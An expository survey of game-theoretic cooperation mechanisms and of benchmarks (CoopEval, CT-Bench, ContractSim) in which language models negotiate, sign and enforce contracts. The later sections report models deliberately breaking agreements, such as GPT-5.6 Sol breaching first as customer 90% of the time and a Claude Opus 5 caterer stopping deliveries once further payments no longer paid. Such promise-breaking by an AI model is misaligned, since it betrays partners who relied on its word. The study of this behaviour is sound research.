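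1. The row agent promises to pay 1.1 if the column agent plays c. Cooperating now gives the column agent 3.1 instead of 3 if the row agent cooperates, and 1.1 instead of 1 if it defects, so c becomes its dominant move. The row agent still defects, and the payoffs are 1.9/1.1.
2. The column agent makes the same promise in return. Now c is dominant for the row agent as well, and both get 2.

Each agent gains from its own promise, and neither has promised to cooperate.

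The result can be worse when agents make their promises at the same time. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) studied a game in which agents first announce payments to each other, which may depend on everyone's moves, and then choose their moves. They prove that the agents do not always reach an efficient outcome, even though everyone knows the payoffs, making a promise costs nothing, and a court enforces every payment. Economists often expect agents in such conditions to bargain their way to an efficient outcome, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase.

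One of their examples is a public good, which benefits both agents whichever agent contributes. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent, the second is worth 3, and contributing a unit costs the contributor 5. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with contributing as the cooperative move.

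Suppose the agents have made promises that would lead both to contribute. The row agent can do better by contributing nothing and promising the column agent slightly more than 1 for contributing alone. The column agent would get slightly more than 0 from contributing and 0 otherwise, so it would contribute, and the row agent would get almost 3 instead of 2. The column agent's promises can't prevent this, because the row agent can cancel them by promising to pay the same amounts back.

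The column agent can do the same to the row agent. Each can therefore secure almost 3 if it can predict the other's promises, but they can get at most a combined 4, so no pair of predictable promises that leads to mutual contribution is stable. Jackson and Wilkie's explanation is that agents use promises to change the game to their own advantage, which may not benefit both. Promises can even do harm, since some games lose their efficient equilibria once agents can promise payments. The abstract of the published version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), states the same general conclusion.

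Whether one-sided promises of payment can achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this work as showing that such promises will not. In the dilemma at the start of this section, an agent that defects and pays the other to cooperate would get slightly less than 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. If each agent promises to pay 1.5 if it defects while the other cooperates, cooperating is dominant for both, and neither can gain by changing its promise. With the 1985 payoffs, however, defecting and paying the other to cooperate would bring almost 4 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is again unstable.

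Whether promises lead to efficient outcomes also depends on which promises are allowed and when agents make them. Earlier studies found that donors' promises to match what others give to a public good can lead to efficient contributions. Jackson and Wilkie attribute this to the narrow range of promises that those studies allowed. Agents with a wider choice have a reason to make other promises, so a designer may get better results by restricting which promises they can make. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports in its abstract that having two agents take turns making promises supports more of a certain type of efficiency than having them promise simultaneously.

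### Offers that depend on a return offer

Taking turns does not always help. In Goranko and Turrini's second dilemma, mutual defection is much less bad:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays c** | 4/4 | 0/5 |
| **Row plays d** | 5/0 | 3/3 |

If the row agent plans to defect, it would have to pay the column agent more than 3 to make it cooperate. The row agent would then get less than 2, compared with 3 from mutual defection. It might hope that the column agent would respond with an equally generous promise. But once the column agent is going to cooperate, it needs to pay only slightly more than 1 to make the row agent cooperate too. The payoffs would then be about 2/6, and the row agent would regret having made the first promise.

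Goranko and Turrini's solution is a conditional offer. The row agent offers to pay the column agent 3 for cooperating, on condition that the column agent promises to pay 3 for the row agent's cooperation. Both promises take effect only if the column agent accepts, and mutual cooperation then gives each agent 4. At exactly 3, cooperating only weakly dominates defecting and mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so slightly higher payments would be safer.

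An accepted conditional offer is much like a signed payment contract. Both take effect only if the two agents agree, and both leave the agents free to choose their moves. The agent that proposes the offer no longer risks making a costly promise and getting little in return.

Conditional offers can also divide the gains more evenly, but they do not stop agents from holding out. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (Goranko and Turrini, 2013) describes a couple choosing between the ballet, worth 5 to her and 3 to him, and a soccer match, worth 3 to her and 5 to him. He offers to pay her 2 if she goes to the match, provided she promises to pay him 1 if he goes. Going to the match together is then worth 4 to each. But going to the ballet together is still an equilibrium, and she prefers it, so she might reject the offer and wait for a better one. In their model, negotiations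 that allow counteroffers can go on forever.

### Staying out of a group agreement

If there are only two agents, either can end the agreement by refusing to take part, but if there are three or more, the others may go ahead without the one that refuses, and that agent may benefit from what they do.

Suppose each of three agents has 1 unit, which it can keep or put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and all three agents then share it equally, whether or not they contributed. This is the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use. If all three contribute, each gets 1.5, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. If one agent stays out, the other two get 1 each by contributing, the same as without an agreement. They have no reason to contribute, so the agent that stays out can expect to get 1 instead of 1.5.

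Now suppose the pool doubles instead, which makes cooperation more valuable. If everyone contributes, all three get 2. If one agent stays out, the other two still contribute because they can get 1.33 each by doing so. The outsider then gets 2.33, although the total falls from 6 to 5. Each agent would therefore like to stay out if the others still contribute. To keep everyone in, an agreement would have to give each agent at least 2.33, or 7 in total. The three can produce at most 6, so no agreement can do this, even with payments between them.

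Ray and Vohra (1997) analysed this problem in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*. In their model, all the agents start in one group, and any subgroup may leave to make its own agreement. Before leaving, agents consider how the others will respond, including whether the remaining group will break up. Agreements are binding within each group, and everyone knows the payoffs. Ray and Vohra prove that with at least three agents there are games in which every binding agreement is inefficient, even after small changes in the payoffs. In their model of a public good, these inefficient cases typically involve one group producing the good while the remaining agents benefit without contributing.

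The number of agents has an irregular effect on whether an efficient agreement is possible. In Ray and Vohra's example of similar firms choosing how much to produce, an efficient agreement is possible with up to four firms or with nine, but the outcome is inefficient with five to eight. The whole group stays together if smaller groups would break up, because an agent then gains nothing by leaving. In the example above, the group stays together when the pool grows by half and breaks up when it doubles.

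The 1985 rule that every agent must accept a deal gives some protection. If nobody can make a deal without the third agent, it gets 1 instead of 2 by staying out, so it has a reason to join. But when the pool doubles, the other two have a reason to make a separate agreement after the third agent refuses, and it can foresee this. Partial offers, which let two secretaries arrange a meeting without the third, would make it easier for the third agent to stay out here. Ray and Vohra also assume that an agent that leaves can never rejoin, so a system that let the pair reopen talks with the outsider might work differently.

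Ray and Vohra's groups always achieve all the gains available to their members, given what outsiders do. Gavan's negotiators might not, since even two of them can settle on mutual defection, and Gavan finds that payments do not prevent this. An agent can offer to pay the other but can't force the other to pay it, so the lowest payoff it might have to accept is the same as in the game without payments.

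### Language models that write their own contracts

Tewolde and colleagues' CoopEval compares several of these mechanisms using language models as players. It covers the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's prices. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, gave the moves neutral labels and did not name the games.

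The tests of contracts and mediators had several steps:

1. Each model proposed a contract or a mediator. A contract set a payment for each move, and a mediator's plan set the move it would make for each number of delegating players.
2. The models saw all the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with a random choice between ties.
3. For a contract, each model decided whether to sign, and the contract took effect only if all of them signed.
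4. The models chose their moves. With a mediator, they could delegate instead.

The researchers also tested repetition with the same partner, where each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and two versions of reputation, where partners changed but could see records of earlier play. None of these mechanisms binds the agents, but repetition can make cooperation rational. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner will stop cooperating after one defection expects 10 points from continuing to cooperate and 7 from defecting.

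The next table gives average scores across the four games, scaled so that universal defection scores 0 and full cooperation scores 1. The last column gives average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, where universal defection yields 1 and full cooperation yields 2.

| | Average score | Score after selection | Prisoner's dilemma payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| **Reputation, with fuller records** | 0.23 | – | 1.36 |
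| **Reputation, with simpler records** | 0.32 | – | 1.41 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

"Selection" means simulating a population that starts with equal shares of each model and in which the models that earn more become more common. Selection removed what little cooperation there was when there was no mechanism, but led to almost complete cooperation with repetition, mediation or contracts. This is good evidence that, at least among the models tested, cooperation under these mechanisms was profitable and not just a result of careless play.

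Contracts' overall lead over mediators came almost entirely from the public goods game, where the average payoff was 1.44 with contracts and 1.24 with mediators, compared with 1.5 for full cooperation. The two did about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest. In some cases, GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant choice but picked its move partly at random to stay unpredictable. With three players, there are more chances for one such agent to undermine cooperation.

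Most proposals were good enough to work. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80–89% of the time. Proposed contracts made cooperation weakly dominant 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game. At least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time, except for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. All players signed the winning contract even more often. A group needed only one good proposal, so a weak model could benefit from a stronger model's contract.

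Contracts also let models gain at each other's expense. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a payoff of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if every player had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have got from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent that could judge a contract's value correctly would have refused one that left it worse off.

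Tewolde and colleagues note that their proof does not rule out bad equilibria. If every agent expects the others to reject all contracts and defect, doing the same is still rational. The high acceptance rates suggest that these models rarely had such expectations, but the test was favourable. In most games, the cooperative outcome paid all players equally, so they had little reason to hold out for a better deal. The software also enforced every signed contract and carried out every mediator's plan. The results therefore indicate how well the models could design and accept commitments when enforcement was certain.

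The study tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. GPT-4o, the oldest, was the only one that often cooperated without a mechanism. Stronger models released since then may write better contracts or be better at exploiting contracts that others write. Tewolde and colleagues also leave two topics for later work: agents trained or equipped for a particular purpose, and games between programs that can read each other's code.

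## Agreements that take time to carry out

The contracts in CoopEval covered one simultaneous choice, and software enforced them immediately. Many agreements take longer to carry out, and somebody has to go first. Suppose a caterer can cook a meal for $6, the meal is worth $10 to a customer, and they agree on a price of $8. If both keep the agreement, each gains $2. If the caterer delivers first, the customer can eat the meal and keep the $8, and the caterer loses $6. If the customer pays first, the caterer can keep the money and cook nothing. An agent that foresees this will refuse to go first, and both miss out on the $2 gain.

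Economists call this the hold-up problem. It can arise even if nobody breaks an agreement outright. Once the caterer has spent $6 on ingredients that it could resell for only $1, the customer can reopen the negotiation and offer $3 for the meal. The caterer loses less by accepting than by reselling, but it still loses $3.

Two agents can limit what they lose to cheating by splitting a large order into instalments. With ten instalments, neither risks more than one by going first. However, the agent that performs second can cheat on the last instalment as freely as in a single exchange, because the other agent has no later instalment to withhold.

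### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game built around this problem. Two players cross a 4 × 4 board from one corner to the opposite one. Every square except the start and the goal is red or blue, and moving onto it uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't get there.

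In the main version, the players can't exchange chips. They can only promise to pay for a number of each other's later moves, and nothing enforces these promises. Suppose the blue player has already paid for all the help that the red player needed. If the red player now keeps its own promise, it loses a chip worth 5 points and gains nothing. Breaking the promise may leave the blue player stuck, with no points.

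Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player could finish alone. On another 20, each needed exactly two chips from the other, and on the remaining 40, only the red player could finish alone. Each of six language models from 2025 played against a copy of itself. Without a contract, the players failed to make 32% of the transfers they had promised on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

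These figures overstate deliberate cheating because they include payments that players lacked the chips to make. On some boards, one player controls both squares next to the goal and may no longer need its partner by the time the partner reaches them. The incentive to cheat is strongest on these boards, yet the controlling player broke about 30% of its promises, no more than the overall average. Carelessness or a lack of chips may explain many of the missed payments.

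Wyse and colleagues also let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. They tested three kinds:

- **Coded tile contract:** The contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. The software transfers the chip when the partner moves onto the square, and a player that has no chip to give scores 0.
- **Coded points contract:** A player that reaches the goal gives its partner an agreed number of points, up to 20.
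- **Natural-language contract:** The players agree in conversation on the squares they will pay for. At every move, another model reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move. If it does, the software transfers the chip.

Coded tile contracts raised the players' joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the most they could earn together. The points contract (0.78) and the natural-language contract (0.75) made little difference on average.

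The hold-up problem probably explains part of the gain from tile contracts. In another version of the game, where players could exchange chips immediately and nobody had to wait for a promised payment, tile contracts raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

The stronger player gained little from contracts. On the boards where only the red player could finish alone, tile contracts raised the blue player's average reward by 68% but had no significant effect on the red player's. Both could have gained, since paying for one of the blue player's moves costs the red player 5 points and the blue player could offer up to 20 points in return. Even with points contracts, only 10% of these games left both players better off than they could have been alone.

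Most models played each board once with each kind of contract, but GPT-4.1 played five times. The averages above combine 480 pairings of model and board, so the gain from tile contracts is unlikely to be due to chance. Results for one model on one type of board are much less certain, as they are often based on 20 games.

### When the terms do not cover everything

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't settle what the agents should do in every situation they may face. The contracts in CT-Bench were often incomplete. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the tile and natural-language contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player on average, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game.

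After agreeing to a natural-language contract, players proposed 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 after agreeing to a coded tile contract, and they accepted about half as many. Both players finished in 79% of games with a tile contract, 61% without any contract and 46% with a natural-language one. When a model declined to trade, it mentioned the existing contract in 94% of cases under natural-language contracts and 74% under tile contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language contract and stopped looking for the help they still needed.

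This explanation fits the numbers, but the two kinds of contract differed in more than their wording. Players with a tile contract saw a list of the covered squares and had to approve it before the contract took effect. Players with a natural-language contract could only look back at their conversation, which makes a missing square easier to overlook. The model that interpreted the conversations wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, too few to matter.

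Agreements also have gaps because nobody knows in advance what will happen. ContractSim, a catering game that Sajja and colleagues designed, lasts eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes in even-numbered ones. The two sides can't communicate or renegotiate after they sign. In the most uncertain environments, ingredient prices change, stored ingredients spoil, and as little as half of an order may arrive.

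Suppose the caterer's first delivery is two pizzas, two pastas and two soups, which require four units each of mozzarella, basil and tomato. If the caterer orders six units of each, it pays $36 at average prices but has only a 42% chance of receiving enough of all three. To be certain, it has to order eight of each, for $48. The dishes are worth only $42 to a customer that places a low value on them. Leftover ingredients make later deliveries cheaper, but guaranteeing a delivery of this size is still expensive.

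Clauses that cover shortfalls can make such a contract more attractive. They might let the caterer carry missing dishes over to the next delivery, replace a pizza with two pastas, or accept a lower payment. The caterer could then order fewer spare ingredients, because a short shipment would not put it in breach of the contract.

Sajja and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate in all nine pairings, three times in each of six environments. In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, the contracts benefited both sides in all nine pairings. When uncertainty was high, they did so in seven pairings if the customer's values were higher and in only three if they were low.

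None of the contracts included any of these clauses for shortfalls. When prompted to consider such clauses, the models added more, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. So leaving out the clauses was probably not the models' only mistake. They may also have promised too much for the price or written clauses that didn't address the likely shortfalls.

The models could have done better even without knowing each other's private information. A simple bargaining program that started with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached found contracts that benefited both sides, even under high uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favors this program, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many minimum demands and kept the best reliable contracts, while the result for each pair of models is an average of three.

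The test also covers only a narrow kind of incompleteness. The prompts required the agents to state every price, quantity and payment, so they had little chance to leave terms vague. Contracts with larger gaps would also raise the question of who decides what the missing terms mean.

### Breaking a contract on purpose

Even a contract that covers every situation may give an agent a reason to stop carrying it out. In one of the ready-made contracts that Sajja and colleagues used to test compliance, the caterer owes two of each dish in each of five deliveries, for a total of $180. By week 7, the customer has paid $173 and received three deliveries. The last two will bring the caterer only $7 more, but their ingredients cost about $48 at average prices. A caterer that cares only about its profit will stop delivering unless it has plenty of ingredients left over. Scheduling payments later would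 reduce this temptation but give the customer more opportunity to take the food without paying.

The table shows the results against a cooperative partner by model and role. The baseline is a program that maximises its payoff while keeping the contract whenever its partner does. The customer's payoff includes a $200 budget, which it keeps if there is no deal.

| | Broke the contract first as customer | Customer's payoff | Broke the contract first as caterer | Caterer's payoff |
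|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 27% | $347 | 42% | $54 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 44% | $356 | 16% | $41 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 90% | $366 | 29% | $55 |
| **Baseline program** | 0% | $344 | 3% | $49 |

The baseline caterer still broke 3% of its contracts because it sometimes received too few ingredients. Such bad luck doesn't explain why the models broke contracts. In the uncertain environments, they did so about as often when a careful caterer had a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract as when it had a 55% chance. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered everything until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

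The models were better at limiting their own losses than at honoring agreements. When a customer paid nothing from the start, GPT-5.6 Sol bought no ingredients and lost nothing. Claude Opus 5 took longer to stop buying and lost about $20 on average.

Simple instructions made the models much less likely to break a contract first. Sajja and colleagues told some models to avoid being the first to break the contract, and told others that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they broke one. The rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models also earned less. When they received both instructions, customers earned close to what the baseline program did, so they gave up most of what they had gained by cheating. Caterers earned much less than the baseline, perhaps because they bought too many spare ingredients.

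### Whether it was irrational to break the contract

In the default version of the game, the only penalty for a breach was that the partner would stop performing. The prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff, which a customer could do by withholding its final payment after the last delivery. GPT-5.6 Sol gained $166 from its contracts as a customer, compared with $144 for the baseline. These breaches show that the model was an unreliable partner, but not that it reasoned badly.

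Some other breaches were probably mistakes. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of the caterers'. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the fewest contracts as a caterer but earned $8 less than the baseline.

Sajja and colleagues nevertheless argue that keeping a contract can be rational even in a single encounter. They rely on the philosopher Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice. A resolute agent compares complete plans before it acts, adopts the best one and carries it out, even if it would later gain by changing course. David Gauthier made a similar argument for agents that limit their own pursuit of gain so that others will accept them as partners.

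In the example at the start of this section, suppose the caterer can tell whether the customer plans to pay before agreeing to deliver. The caterer then delivers only if the customer plans to pay, so the customer gains $2 by planning to pay and nothing by planning not to. But once the meal has arrived, the customer would get $10 by keeping its money, so the plan works only if the customer can stick to it against its own immediate interest. A resolute agent is disposed to keep its word, so it doesn't need an outside enforcer.

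The argument requires a contract that benefits both sides and that the partner is free to refuse. The partner also has to know the agent's real plan, since an agent that only seems trustworthy could get the meal and keep the $8. Sajja and colleagues suggest that the partner might learn the plan from past conduct or by simulating the agent. Wyse and colleagues are less optimistic about reputation, because someone can start and shut down an AI agent at any time, so it may not have a stable record to judge.

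In ContractSim's compliance test, the partner had already accepted the contract and couldn't see the model's plan, so the model couldn't win more deals by being resolute. The argument for being resolute therefore doesn't show that the model's breaches were irrational. It is a reason to build agents that keep their word, provided that others can recognise them.

Resolute choice doesn't rule out small breaches, even when the partner knows the plan. Suppose the customer openly plans to pay $7 instead of the agreed $8. The caterer still gains $1, so it may accept, and the customer gains $3 instead of $2. The agreed price then means little, and the customer is in effect holding out for a lower one.

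An agent can discourage some small, early breaches by threatening to stop performing if its partner breaches. For example, a customer that underpays a caterer for the first of ten meals risks losing the other nine. This threat doesn't work after the last delivery, although a caterer that foresaw a large breach at that point could refuse to sign. Both responses may fail to deter a breach that is small and late, so agents may still need outside enforcement or the prospect of further dealings.

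### What a longer future changes

If the caterer and customer expect to make the same exchange repeatedly, the customer must compare one free meal with the deals it would lose. Suppose the caterer never delivers again after a missed payment. Not paying gives the customer $10 once, while paying gives it $2 each time. The customer does better by paying if it values each exchange more than 80% as much as the one before. More generally, this threshold is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff from cheating, *R* the payoff when both comply and *P* the payoff when neither does.

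A longer future can also make it harder to reach an agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) studies this in a model of two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to keep it. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. While they hold out, both suffer from not cooperating. Once one gives in, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the deal determines their payoffs from cooperating. If either cheats, cooperation ends for good as soon as the other notices.

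A deal is enforceable if the following holds for both states:

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)]

Here *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, so a low *r* means they care a lot about the future. Δ is the time it takes to notice cheating, *a* is the yearly payoff from cheating unnoticed, *c* is the yearly cost of not cooperating, and *z* is what a state gets each year from the deal.

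In one of Fearon's examples, each state gets 1 a year from its preferred deal, 0 from the other deal, and loses 5 a year without a deal, with a discount rate of 10%. If we also suppose that a state gets 2 a year while cheating, the state with the worse deal will comply as long as the other would notice cheating within about 12.5 years. An equal split would be easier to enforce, because both states would comply even if cheating took up to 15 years to notice. The state with the worse terms gains the most by cheating, so a very one-sided deal may be worthless even to the state it favors, because the other may not comply.

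Enforcement is therefore easy in this example, but bargaining may still be hard. In the least efficient equilibrium, the states take a year to agree on average, with a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. Each state's expected payoff is no higher than if it had accepted the worse deal immediately, because the expected loss from delay cancels the expected gain from getting the better deal.

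If the discount rate falls to 5%, the states can tolerate a 25-year delay in noticing cheating, but they also take two years to agree. Caring more about the future makes a favourable deal more valuable, because the winner benefits from it for longer. It also makes the loss from waiting smaller relative to that gain. Fearon finds the same pattern when each state is unsure how much the other loses from delay. A state that loses less by waiting then holds out longer, which convinces the other that it won't accept poor terms.

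The result depends on the states having only two deals to choose from. If they know each other's payoffs and can propose any compromise, they may agree at once, as the wall-painting agents did. If they can propose any compromise but each has private information, some equilibria involve long delays and others don't, so the theory doesn't settle what effect a longer future will have.

Fearon's evidence from trade talks fits the model but is not a systematic test. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their key concessions only when the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon warns that such cases can make enforcement seem less important than it is. Governments that expect an agreement to fail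 may never negotiate seriously, so researchers who study only serious negotiations will miss them.

ContractSim tested only how the prospect of future contracts affects compliance, because it told the models about that prospect after their current contracts were fixed. The models then broke fewer contracts. If they had been told before negotiating, they might also have held out longer for better terms.
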